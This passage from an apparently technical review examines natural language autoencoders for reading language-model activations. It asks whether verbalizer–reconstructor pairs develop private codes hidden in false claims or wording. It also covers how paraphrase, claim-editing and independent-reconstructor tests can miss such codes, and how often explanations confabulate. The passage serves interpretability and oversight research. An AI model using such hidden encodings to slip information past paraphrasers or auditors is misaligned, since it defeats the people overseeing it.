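An NLA explanation of 500 tokens is about two kilobytes long, at roughly four characters per token. If the same limit applied to NLAs, about 6 of the 40 bits would survive, enough to distinguish 64 activations instead of a trillion. The limit may not apply, because Roger and Greenblatt measured it only for the hiding methods they built.

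They also point out that the paraphraser must be too weak to read the hidden information and preserve it. In most of their experiments, GPT-4 hid the bits and the less capable GPT-3.5 paraphrased the text. They assumed that developers would choose the paraphraser after training, so that the model hiding the information couldn't adapt to it. A developer who used the same paraphraser during NLA training would lose this protection, because the verbalizer could learn a code that survives paraphrasing.

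A large drop in FVE after a rewrite doesn't prove that there was a code, because the paraphraser may have damaged the plain meaning. A small drop is reassuring, but it is an average and could hide a rarely used code. Suppose an NLA with an FVE of 0.70 used a code for only one activation in 1,000, and rewriting reduced the FVE on those activations to zero. The average would fall by 0.0007. A developer who worries about rare but dangerous thoughts should look at the worst cases as well as the average.

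### What rewriting costs in large NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model paraphrase their explanations, shuffle the bullet points and translate the text into French. Each change caused only a small drop in FVE, and the drops didn't grow during training. Translation is a particularly useful check because it replaces almost every word.

Two other rewrites caused large drops. One removed contradictory claims to make the explanation coherent, and the other compressed it to two or three sentences. The gap may also have grown later in training. The team doesn't count these drops as clear evidence of a code, because both rewrites remove information. That is fair for the summaries, but the coherence result is more ambiguous. Two contradictory claims can't both be true, so the deleted text must have included false statements. Either those statements or the true ones deleted with them carried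 the missing information.

Dingeto applied similar changes to a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. The original explanations had a reconstruction score of 0.84, measured as cosine similarity on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | 89% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
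| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

The reconstructor seems to rely on the general meaning of the content words. If the score had depended mainly on the choice between synonyms, replacing them would have destroyed it, but paraphrasing and synonym replacement lowered it by only 11–17%. That drop could come from a small code, the paraphraser's mistakes, or both.

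Denamganaï expected to find a private dialect and recorded that prediction before testing a released NLA for the same model on 60 conversations. An outside model rewrote each explanation, and Denamganaï measured the angle between the activations rebuilt from the old and new versions. Denamganaï then divided this angle by the angle that results from using the explanation of a different activation. A value of 0 means that the rewrite changed nothing, and 1 means that it changed the rebuilt activation as much as describing the wrong conversation would.

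The median drop from rewriting was 2.1%, so the prediction was wrong. The reconstructor also matched explanations to the right activation among 40 candidates 91.7% of the time, both before and after rewriting. Shuffling the words caused a 15.2% drop, and Denamganaï concludes that whatever convention the two halves share concerns word order more than word choice. But shuffling English text also removes much of its plain meaning, so this drop isn't by itself evidence of a code.

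Three details leave some room for doubt:

- At the same amount of changed wording, the outside model's rewrites did more damage than replacing words with the verbalizer's own likeliest alternatives. The difference was 0.073 on the same scale ($p = 0.041$), even though only the rewrites were supposed to preserve the meaning.
- About one rewrite in 20 cost more than 25%, and nobody could tell which ones from reading them.
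- The outside model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, comes from the same pretrained model as the NLA. It may preserve conventions that both inherited, which is the danger that Roger and Greenblatt tried to avoid by using a weaker paraphraser.

These are small effects in one NLA. They make it unlikely that most of its score depends on a code in the wording, but they don't show that the wording carries nothing extra.

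### Replacing the reconstructor

Another approach is to give the same explanation to a second reconstructor that was trained without seeing any of the verbalizer's explanations. Both reconstructors should be able to use information written in plain English, but only the one trained with the verbalizer should be able to use a private code.

Dingeto did this in what the paper calls a sandbox, where the correct content of every explanation is known. Small language models, with eight layers and activations of 256 numbers, were trained on 120,000 short stories. Each story filled a fixed template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, all from short lists. Dingeto read the activation after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so the activation couldn't contain either of those two.

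An NLA then had to describe the activation by naming all five items. To find out which words the reconstruction depended on, Dingeto changed one claim at a time. If $\tilde r(z)$ is the reconstruction score for explanation $z$, and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same explanation with claim $c$ changed, the grounding of the claim is

$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's explanation scored 0.94 out of 1, although four of its five claims were false:

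| Item | In the story | In the explanation | Drop in score when the claim changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstructor hardly used the one true claim, but it depended on "market", "mirror" and "paint". The activation contained nothing about painting, so the word "paint" could only have given the reconstructor information about something else.

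False words that the reconstruction depended on appeared in all five standard runs, three with these stories and two with stories about a marketplace. In the affected slots, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 0.30 to 0.80. When Dingeto switched to an independent reconstructor, the share of grounded claims in the coded slots fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23. True claims stayed grounded, which wouldn't have happened if the new reconstructor were just worse at reconstruction.

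Dingeto also tried an independent reconstructor trained on templates with different wording and item order. The results were within about 0.05 of the earlier ones. The code was therefore a set of meanings for the slot words that only the original pair shared, and it didn't depend on a quirk of the template.

Denamganaï reports that Anurin (2026) ran a rougher version of this test on large models, giving explanations from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. The explanations were still usable, but the switch lowered reconstruction quality by the equivalent of about 20–60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The NLA for Gemma-3-27B gained 0.33 in FVE from reinforcement learning, so a loss of that size would take it from 0.71 to between 0.51 and 0.64. Private code can't account for all of the loss, because the two target models also represent the same text differently.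 A fairer test would use a separately trained reconstructor for the same target model.

### Why the results differ

The sandbox differs from a large NLA in several ways that make codes more likely. Its explanations contain only five choices, all from short lists, while a large NLA has hundreds of tokens to describe the topic, tone, grammar and likely next word. The large NLA can probably keep improving for a long time by adding true information, whereas the sandbox soon has none left to add.

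The small target models also lost information about the place and the object, because nothing later in the story depended on them. They had to retain the name, which the story mentioned again after the activation. If the activation holds only a trace of the place, naming the right place barely improves the reconstruction, so the word can be used for something else. When Dingeto applied a remedy called RECAP, which trains the target models to keep such facts easy to read, no codes appeared in any of the five runs. This supports the idea that the lost information made room for codes, although RECAP might also prevent them in other ways.

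The warm start doesn't explain the difference, because Dingeto's pairs also began with supervised training on correct descriptions and still developed codes. Strength of training may matter, since a pair trained hard with only five words available could have no way to improve except by developing a code. But no experiment has trained small and large NLAs under matched conditions, so this is a guess.

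One result suggests that the problem isn't limited to artificial stories. Dingeto trained an NLA on Pythia-160M, a small language model that had learned from ordinary text. The reconstruction depended on 48% of the words that the NLA's explanations attributed to the text, but only 6% of them were there. Some of the false words may have been helpful in an ordinary way. If an explanation has "doctor" where the text has "nurse", any reader still learns something about the topic. The result therefore shows that false wording can contribute a lot to reconstructing a real model's activations, but not how much of that wording is private.

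In the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, by contrast, Dingeto found that changing a specific claim had a clear effect only about 2% of the time. That makes it unlikely that the NLA uses a code in which individual details matter as much as "market" and "mirror" did. But the method isn't very sensitive, so the true figure could be higher.

The tests also look for different things, which explains part of the apparent disagreement:

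| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, reorder or translate the explanation | A code in the choice or order of words | A code in the choice of claims, or one that the paraphraser preserves |
| Change or delete one claim | Dependence on a particular false claim | A code spread over many claims |
| Use an independent reconstructor | A convention that only the original pair shares | A convention that both reconstructors learned from the same data |

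### When the code is in the claims

A good paraphraser preserves every claim, true or false. It might turn "Mia is at the market carrying a mirror" into "Mia has a mirror with her at the market". The words that matter to the reconstructor are still there, so the score would probably hardly change. Passing a paraphrase test therefore can't rule out codes like those in the sandbox. Even translation might not help, since a reconstructor built from a multilingual model could treat the French word for "market" much like the English one.

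False claims can also carry more information than synonyms. In Dingeto's stories, the name has 20 possible values, the place and object 12 each, and the activity and ending 8 each. The number of possible explanations is

$$20 \times 12 \times 12 \times 8 \times 8 = 184{,}320$$

which is about 17.5 bits from just five words. The activity and ending account for 6 of these bits. Since the activation can't contain either item, a verbalizer could use all 6 for something else without giving up a single true statement that it had any basis for making.

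*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a test on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which an NLA was given a deliberately false warm start. Its final FVE of 0.68 was close to a normal NLA's, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible given the text.

The experimenters offer two explanations. One is that a few true details are enough for the reconstructor to work from. Claude nearly always quoted the final word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything else up, and an NLA trained only on the part of each summary that described the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. The other is that the false claims vary with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. Claude may invent different falsehoods for a recipe than for a news report, even when the falsehoods aren't obviously about food or politics.

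The true details probably explain much of the score, but perhaps not all. After the false warm start, the FVE was only 0.33, although the summaries already quoted the final word. Reinforcement learning then doubled the FVE, while the share of plausible claims rose from 0.08% to 0.7%. Something other than plausible claims must have improved, and it may simply have been false statements on the right theme. For example, the NLA described a text about an exercise routine as a book about exercise programmes. A human reader would still learn the topic from this false description, so it is hardly a hidden code.

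An independent reconstructor might not expose the pattern if it came from the way Claude invents falsehoods, because a reconstructor trained on the same false summaries could learn it too. The convention would then be hidden from human readers, even though it was not private to one pair.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence against a strong code of this kind in their NLA for Opus 4.6. They deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it most, followed by false claims related to the text, then unrelated false claims. A code that used arbitrary falsehoods, like the one in the sandbox, should have made some of the unrelated claims important to the reconstruction. The trend held on average but was noisy for individual texts.

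Deleting one claim at a time could still miss a code that repeats its information in several places, just as ablating one component can miss a backup pathway. In Denamganaï's measurements of the released NLA, changing one token moved the rebuilt activation by only 1.6 degrees, while the rebuilt activation was already about 22 degrees away from the real one. Moving it by 22 degrees would take changes to about 62 tokens.

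A stronger test would remove all the false claims at once. A model that can see the original text would correct or delete them, and the experimenters would compare the resulting loss with the loss from deleting the same amount of true text. Roger and Greenblatt tried something similar for reasoning, with a paraphraser that saw the question and kept only the information relevant to answering it. If an NLA kept most of its score after such a rewrite, a developer would have much better evidence than a paraphrase test can give. The test would still not cover claims about the target model's intentions, because nobody can check those against the text.

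### What longer training could change

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough training would eventually produce a code, and there is a reason to agree. Information that is both true and readable may become harder to add as the FVE rises. If so, training would increasingly reward the verbalizer for helping the reconstructor in other ways.

The evidence on how training affects the text is mixed. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that the share of plausible claims in its normal NLA fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their NLA stayed roughly flat. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with the standard recipe, explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also gained unsupported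 details and writing defects. The studies used different models and judged claims differently, which may explain the disagreement. None found that better reconstruction made false claims rarer in a normally trained NLA.

An increase in false claims provides more text that could carry a code, but it doesn't prove that one is forming. Developers should therefore repeat the tests at several points in training. A constant gap of 5% may only reflect the paraphraser's errors, but a gap that grows from 1% to 5% suggests that the pair increasingly depends on something other than the plain meaning.

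Rewarding true claims directly is one possible remedy. Bazzani and Mossing did this for 50 extra rounds at the end of training, using a language model as the judge. Claims that the judge could check against the text became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the experimenters had added to the activations. When they rewarded truth throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The reward also applies only to claims that a judge can verify, so a code could survive in the wording or in statements about what the model is thinking.

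Chen changes the reconstruction objective instead. In a standard NLA, the reconstructor makes a single best guess, so an explanation gets no credit for conveying which activations are possible. Suppose one explanation fits the activations $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and another fits $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The best single guess is $(0, 0)$ in both cases, and the squared error is always 1, so both explanations earn the same reward although they rule out different activations. Chen's Flow-NLA models the range of activations that fit an explanation, so it can give credit for this information. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported details and writing defects. That should leave less room for a code made of false claims, but only an independent reconstructor or a similar test could show whether one had formed anyway.

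## Are the claims in a readable explanation true?

An NLA's explanations can mislead an auditor by being wrong, even if they contain no private code. In the NLAs Anthropic has released, most claims have no support in the text the target model was reading, although the explanations usually get the topic right. A high FVE is weak evidence that the claims are true, because a sentence can identify the right activation and still describe it incorrectly.

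### Useful explanations with false details

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split the explanations of four released NLAs into separate claims and compare each claim with the source text. This judge had to quote the relevant passage to mark a claim as supported or contradicted, and it marked all other claims as unsupported. Another judge, which saw only the explanation, had to identify properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, and pick the real continuation from ten candidates.

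| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Text properties identified | Continuations identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

An explanation from a Qwen NLA shows how an explanation can be useful but mostly wrong. The source text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the text was revealing a real name, but the names it gave were Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader could use it to pick the right continuation from a list and still get the name wrong.

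These percentages overstate the rate of false claims, because a claim that the text doesn't support can still be true of it. For Qwen, they probably don't overstate it by much. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* used a more lenient test, whether claims were plausible given the text, and only 7.6% of the claims from its own fully trained NLA for the same model passed.

In the NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though true claims helped the reconstruction more on average. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training procedure on three open models, an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose along with the FVE (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90).

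The explanations also became more informative during those runs. Lek and colleagues measured this with pairs of similar texts, such as one where Alice lends Bob a book and one where Bob lends Alice a book. A judge had to say who lent the book in one of the texts, given either the explanation of that text or the explanation of the other. After the warm start, the right explanation typically made the correct answer two to three times as probable as the wrong explanation did. Within a few hundred updates, the ratio rose to between 3 and 11.

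### Picking out an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying an activation and describing it, which shows how an explanation can be both informative and false. In their example, the explanation is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words about apology may be all the reconstructor needs, in which case deleting the claim about softening bad news would not change the score.

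If that claim were replaced with a false one, that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words moved the rebuilt activation closer to or further from the real one. A false claim scores as well as a true one if it brings the rebuilt activation equally close. An intervention would distinguish the two claims, because suppressing the activation should make the model blunter if the claim about bad news is true, and the claim about social class doesn't predict that effect.

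Most words in a real explanation probably have some effect on the reconstruction. Denamganaï measured how small the effect of one false detail can be. An explanation of one conversation contained nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" makes that claim false and leaves the other eight unchanged.

A one-word change moves this NLA's rebuilt activation by only about 1.6 degrees, compared with an existing error of about 22 degrees, and the movement is almost at right angles to that error. For angles this small, Pythagoras' theorem gives a good approximation of the new error:

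$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

The error grows by only about 0.06 degrees. It would have grown by the full 1.6 degrees if the edit had pushed the rebuilt activation directly away from the real one. But an activation in this model has 3,584 dimensions, and in a space that large almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. To push the rebuilt activation directly away, the reconstructor would have to treat the false word as specifically wrong for this activation, and nothing in its training teaches it to do that.

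The calculation agrees with what Denamganaï found on average across conversations:

| Change to the explanation | Average increase in the error |
|---|---|
| Make one claim false | 0.06° |
| Reword it lightly and keep every claim | 1.78° |
| Replace it with the explanation of another activation | 23.86° |

Rewording a true explanation therefore increased the reconstruction error about thirty times as much as inserting a false claim did. A developer who used this error to check individual claims would mostly be measuring word choice.

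### Telling a true account from a false one

In October 2026 Denamganaï turned this into a direct test of what an auditor needs to do, which is tell a true account of an activation from a false one. The reconstructor stood in for the auditor. It rebuilt an activation from each candidate account, and the account whose rebuilt activation was closer to the real one, measured by cosine similarity, was picked as true. The reconstructor has an advantage over a human reader, because it was trained with the verbalizer and can compare its result with the real activation.

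For each of 40 conversations, the NLA's own explanation competed with eight explanations of other conversations. It won all 320 comparisons. Then it competed with rivals that were almost identical but contained one false claim, and it won only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, based on 35 conversations, so the result is

$$\frac{60.2 - 50}{6.7} \approx 1.5$$

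standard errors above chance. The 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%. The reconstructor may therefore have no ability to recognise the false claim, or it may recognise it nearly three times in four.

Other results suggest a weak ability to reject false claims. Denamganaï also swapped single words in six mechanical ways that didn't deliberately make a claim false, and the original explanation beat these versions 48.0–50.9% of the time. Denamganaï had predicted the opposite, that fluent false claims would be harder to reject than clumsy swaps. Against versions with one, two or four false claims, the original won 56–64% of comparisons, with no clear improvement as the number grew. But even the versions with four false claims differed from the original by only one or two words, so this was a weak test of larger falsehoods.

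The test also assumes that the NLA's own explanation is true. The figure of 92.6% that Lek and colleagues report for a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA makes that doubtful, although it comes from different texts. If the claim that a rival changes was already false, neither account is right about it, and even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer the original. Suppose this was true of half the rivals and the original won half of those comparisons by chance. An overall rate of 60.2% would then mean that the original won about 70% of the comparisons that had a right answer. The reconstructor may therefore be somewhat better at recognising true claims than the overall rate suggests, but this would be of little help to an auditor, who doesn't know which of the original claims were true.

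Both results make sense given the training objective. Training compares each rebuilt activation with one target and never presents a false account of that target for the NLA to rule out. It therefore rewards capturing the large differences between activations, but hardly rewards capturing the small difference between "trademark" and "copyright". Denamganaï proposes adding comparisons between true and rival accounts to the objective. That would require accounts known to be true, which auditors lack for the claims they care about most, such as what the model is planning.

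### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto's audit of a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA covers many more claims. A language model selected 1,517 specific claims from explanations of web text. Another model rewrote each explanation to make exactly one claim false, and Dingeto measured that claim's grounding. The reconstruction score, originally 0.84, fell by more than 0.02 for only 4.2% of the claims, by more than 0.05 for 2.1%, and by more than 0.10 for 1.6%.

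The result depends heavily on the quality of the edits. With one language model as the editor, only 68.4% of the edits changed a single claim and nothing else. Most of the others also rewrote surrounding text, which made grounding look about seven times as common as it was. Dingeto finally used Gemma-4-12B, which made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

Dingeto calls the figure of about 2% a lower bound because the method can miss claims that the reconstruction depends on. In a control where the activation was known to contain a particular topic, the method recovered that topic only 28% of the time. If it were equally insensitive to specific claims, the true share would be about $2.1\% / 0.28 = 7.5\%$. This correction is rough because the method could well be less sensitive to details than to topics.

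An ungrounded claim can still be true. In the story about Mia from Dingeto's sandbox, her name was correct, but changing it hardly affected the reconstruction score. The audit therefore shows that a good reconstruction score gives almost no support to most of the specific claims, not that 98% of them are false.

Dingeto's evidence suggests that the reconstruction depends so little on details because the activation often doesn't hold them. Probes recovered specific facts from a single activation about 6% of the time after correction for chance, compared with 18% for the general subject. Dingeto also took 316 false claims for which the right answer was a single token, and looked for that token among the 50 words that the activation most strongly indicated as the next output. It was there for 0.6% of the claims at the layer that the NLA reads, and for 10.1% at layer 27, near the end of the model.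 For many false details, the right answer may not have been in the activation, so the verbalizer wrote something that fitted the topic instead.

### Which claims deserve more trust

An auditor using a current NLA can still do better than trusting all its claims equally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that could be checked against the text and judge whether each was true. Haiku sometimes misclassified claims, so the overall patterns are more reliable than any single verdict.

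Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, a theme is "this is about records of the Joseon dynasty", a king's name is more specific, and an alleged quotation is more specific still. False claims were usually still related to the text. For example, the NLA named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention.

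Claims that recurred across explanations were also more likely to be true. The researchers explained the last ten positions of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim from the final one. Repetition can be informative and still leave many errors. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of claims are true, and that 60% of true claims recur but only 20% of false ones do. Of 100 claims, 24 true ones and 12 false ones would recur, so a recurring claim would have a two-thirds chance of being true. Explanations of neighbouring positions are also not independent evidence. The activations are similar and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it may make the same mistake each time.

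Both rules help least with the claims that matter most for safety. "The text is about access permissions" may well be true, but a developer investigating an incident wants to know details such as which permission the model intended to use and whether it knew that it shouldn't.

The reconstructor is only a weak guide to whether a single claim is true, because the effect of deleting a claim was noisy from one text to the next. Šekrst and Geld also question whether the averages measure truth. A measure of truth should not rank false claims related to the text above unrelated ones, but a measure of closeness to the right activation would, and it would rank true claims about the text highest because they are the closest on average. The flat rate of false claims supports their reading, since training on a score that tracked truth well should have made false claims rarer.

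A stronger check is to edit a claim and see whether the edit can change the model's behaviour. In the couplet about the carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced every mention of a rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, and changed the related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and took the difference $\Delta$. Then they added it to the model's own activation $h$ at the end of the first line:

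$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

When the steering strength $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked about half the time. This is good evidence that the theme of the explanation corresponded to something the model used. It doesn't show that the small details are true, because the researchers changed a theme that ran through the whole explanation and then chose how strongly to apply the difference.

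Šekrst and Geld suggest making this a routine step. An auditor would edit each claim about what an activation does and rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt activation didn't change, the auditor would record the claim as unverified. If it did, the auditor would use the difference to steer the model and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also suggest reporting claims that identify an activation separately from claims about its role, so readers can see which the reconstruction score supports. The procedure seems sensible, but a failed attempt at steering would be hard to interpret. The rabbit edit failed about half the time even though the plan to write "rabbit" was apparently real.

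### Rewarding claims that a judge can check

Selecting better explanations after training helps little. When Dingeto had a judge pick the most truthful of five explanations, the rate of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%, because even the best of the five was usually poor. Training the verbalizer directly for grounding raised the training score, but the verbalizer had mainly merged and rearranged its sentences, and the share of grounded claims in the audit stayed between 2.0% and 2.5%.

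Bazzani and Mossing reported better results in November 2026 from rewarding truth directly. In the last 50 rounds of training, Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text up to the chosen position, along with four possible continuations. It gave each explanation a score $s$ from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and training added

$$0.0213 \times \frac{s - 5}{4}$$

to the reconstruction reward. An explanation with a score of 9 gained 0.0213, and one with a score of 1 lost as much. The researchers chose the constant so that accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in the reward.

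Checkable claims became substantially more accurate. But accuracy here is the share of correct claims among those the judge could mark as correct or incorrect, so an NLA can also raise it by making fewer claims. If an explanation makes four correct claims and six incorrect ones, dropping five of the incorrect ones raises its accuracy from 40% to 80% without adding any correct claims.

Explanations became vaguer when Bazzani and Mossing applied the accuracy reward throughout training. One source text described a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward wrote only that the event was probably in a university setting, which is true but much less specific. Limiting the reward to the last 50 rounds mostly avoided this, with a judge's vagueness rating rising only from 3.2 to 3.6.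 Most other evaluations showed no meaningful decline, so the shorter treatment did more than remove information.

The reward covers only checkable claims, so it does not directly encourage accuracy in claims about the author's intent or the model's inner state. Šekrst and Geld propose that auditors treat the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for the error rate on claims that nobody can check. After training that corrects only the checkable claims, this minimum could be far below the true rate, which makes it less useful as a warning. An auditor who saw that the NLA was right about the text might also trust its claims about the model's intentions, even though those had not become more accurate.

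### Training on a range of activations

The Flow-NLA that Lek and colleagues introduced in September 2026 reduces unsupported claims without a judge of truth. To reward explanations for narrowing down the possible activations, training mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into the real activation:

$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

The reconstructor then has to use the explanation to separate the activation from the noise. Suppose the real activation is $(1, 0)$ and the noisy copy is about halfway between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. An explanation that fits only $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ rules out $(0, 1)$, so the reconstructor can recover $(1, 0)$. Flow-NLA repeats this with different amounts of noise and rewards explanations that make the activation easier to recover.

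| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard training | With Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations stayed about as useful as those from standard NLAs for identifying properties of the text, with scores within one percentage point. On Qwen and Apertus, they were a little worse for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, and on Gemma they were a little better.

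Most claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly stops unsupported claims from becoming more common during training, and does little to remove those that the warm start introduced. Its reward still depends on how well the text predicts an activation, so a false phrase that helps the prediction can increase the reward. Lek and colleagues also note that the models were run differently across experiments, which makes it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new objective.

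### Making the target model easier to read

If a detail isn't in the activation, no change to the verbalizer can make it report that detail reliably. Dingeto's RECAP therefore changes the target model. During its training, small linear classifiers read an activation and predict content that the developer has chosen, such as whether a certain word appeared in the recent text. Their errors count towards the model's own training loss:

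$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{heads}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and $w$ sets the weight given to the classifiers. The model learns to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear classifier can read. The classifiers could adapt to the model in ways that other probes can't use, so Dingeto measured the results only with newly trained probes.

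In the sandbox, new NLAs for the RECAP models stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the models' language loss rose by only 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The results were less complete on Pythia-160M, where Dingeto chose 64 common words. Of the words that the NLA attributed to the text, 44% appeared in it, compared with 6% for the ordinary model. The NLA mentioned 29% of the chosen words that were present, up from 7%. Language loss rose by about 0.010 nats, too small to distinguish from zero.

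A probe read the same activations more accurately than the NLA did. When both correctly named the same number of words, about 80% of the probe's answers were correct, compared with at most 63% for any version of the NLA. Dingeto therefore recommends using the probe to check the explanation. The probe distinguished the NLA's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965 on the RECAP model and 0.823 on the ordinary model.

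The probe also detected deliberate edits. Dingeto simulated an attacker who replaces a true word in an explanation with a false one, chosen to preserve the reconstruction score as well as possible. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, but the attacker's chosen word lowered it by only 0.022. The reconstruction score was therefore almost useless as a warning, while the probe still detected the false words with an AUROC of 0.952. On the ordinary model, the probe did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.508, so reading the activation directly isn't enough if the model doesn't keep the content readable.

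RECAP protects only the content that a developer chooses in advance. For other words, the probe did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one. Protection can also fail for the chosen content. With 512 mostly rare words, the first version of the classifiers achieved a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, and a new probe could not recover any of the words. Balancing the loss fixed this but increased the penalty to the language model to 0.14–0.20 nats.

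The benefit fades if later training leaves out the classifiers. Within 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the AUROC of new probes fell from about 0.99 to about 0.84, not far above the ordinary model's 0.78. Applying the classifiers at every tenth step preserved most of the benefit. But a developer can't add RECAP to a finished model without training it further, and Dingeto hasn't tested it on any model larger than Pythia-160M.

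Finally, content that a probe can read may not affect the model's behaviour. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour hardly changed. RECAP can therefore help a developer check whether an explanation is right about what an activation contains, but only for content that someone thought to put on the list, which would not include a goal that nobody suspected.

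## Does the explanation report the activation or the explainer's guess?

An explanation can be true without being evidence about the target model. Suppose a verbalizer receives an activation from a text about the United States, and an auditor asks for the country's currency. The verbalizer outputs "the dollar". It may have read the dollar from the activation, or it may have read only "United States" and supplied the currency from its own training. The answer is correct either way, but in the second case it is not evidence that the target model was representing the dollar.

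### Answering from the text alone

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) define privileged information as what someone can learn by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. To check whether a test requires privileged information, they give the question and the original text to a language model that receives no activations. If this model does as well as the verbalizer, a good score doesn't show that the verbalizer learned anything beyond the text.

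They tried this on six sets of factual questions that earlier papers had used to evaluate verbalizers, such as which sport an athlete plays. The table gives average accuracy for two models with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | What it receives | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA verbalizer | Activations from every position | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | The activation from one position | 0.38 | 0.27 |
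| Ordinary prompt | Only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A verbalizer doesn't see the original text but may be able to infer it from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then had an ordinary language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. With activations from every position, this two-step method scored 0.82 on currencies, where the LatentQA verbalizer scored 0.79, and 0.76 on athletes' sports, where the verbalizer scored 0.84. These tests therefore can't rule out that verbalizers also answer by reconstructing the text, though the results don't prove that they do.

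### Facts that only one model knows

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizer had never seen. In one version, each person's attributes fitted their name, so a reader could guess the country from the name. The LatentQA verbalizer got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target model, accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the new model had learned, which strongly suggests that the verbalizer was guessing from the names. With invented names and invented attributes, both verbalization methods scored zero on every question.

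The facts may have been hard to read from the activations by any method, which makes the zeros less conclusive. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per question, a probe trained on the target model's activations scored only 0.18–0.38, while guessing would score about 0.10 or more.

In the reverse experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target model. A verbalizer that reported only the target model's knowledge should have scored zero, but the LatentQA verbalizer scored between 0.12 and 0.45. Lucky guesses may account for part of this, but the verbalizer drew even those from a list of answers that the target model had never learned.

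These experiments used small models and didn't include NLAs. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so the two share most of their knowledge and would often make the same guess. This makes it harder to tell whether an explanation contains the target's knowledge or the verbalizer's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score well on all five tests they used to track NLA training. They use those tests only to compare NLAs with one another.

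### Claims the transcript doesn't settle

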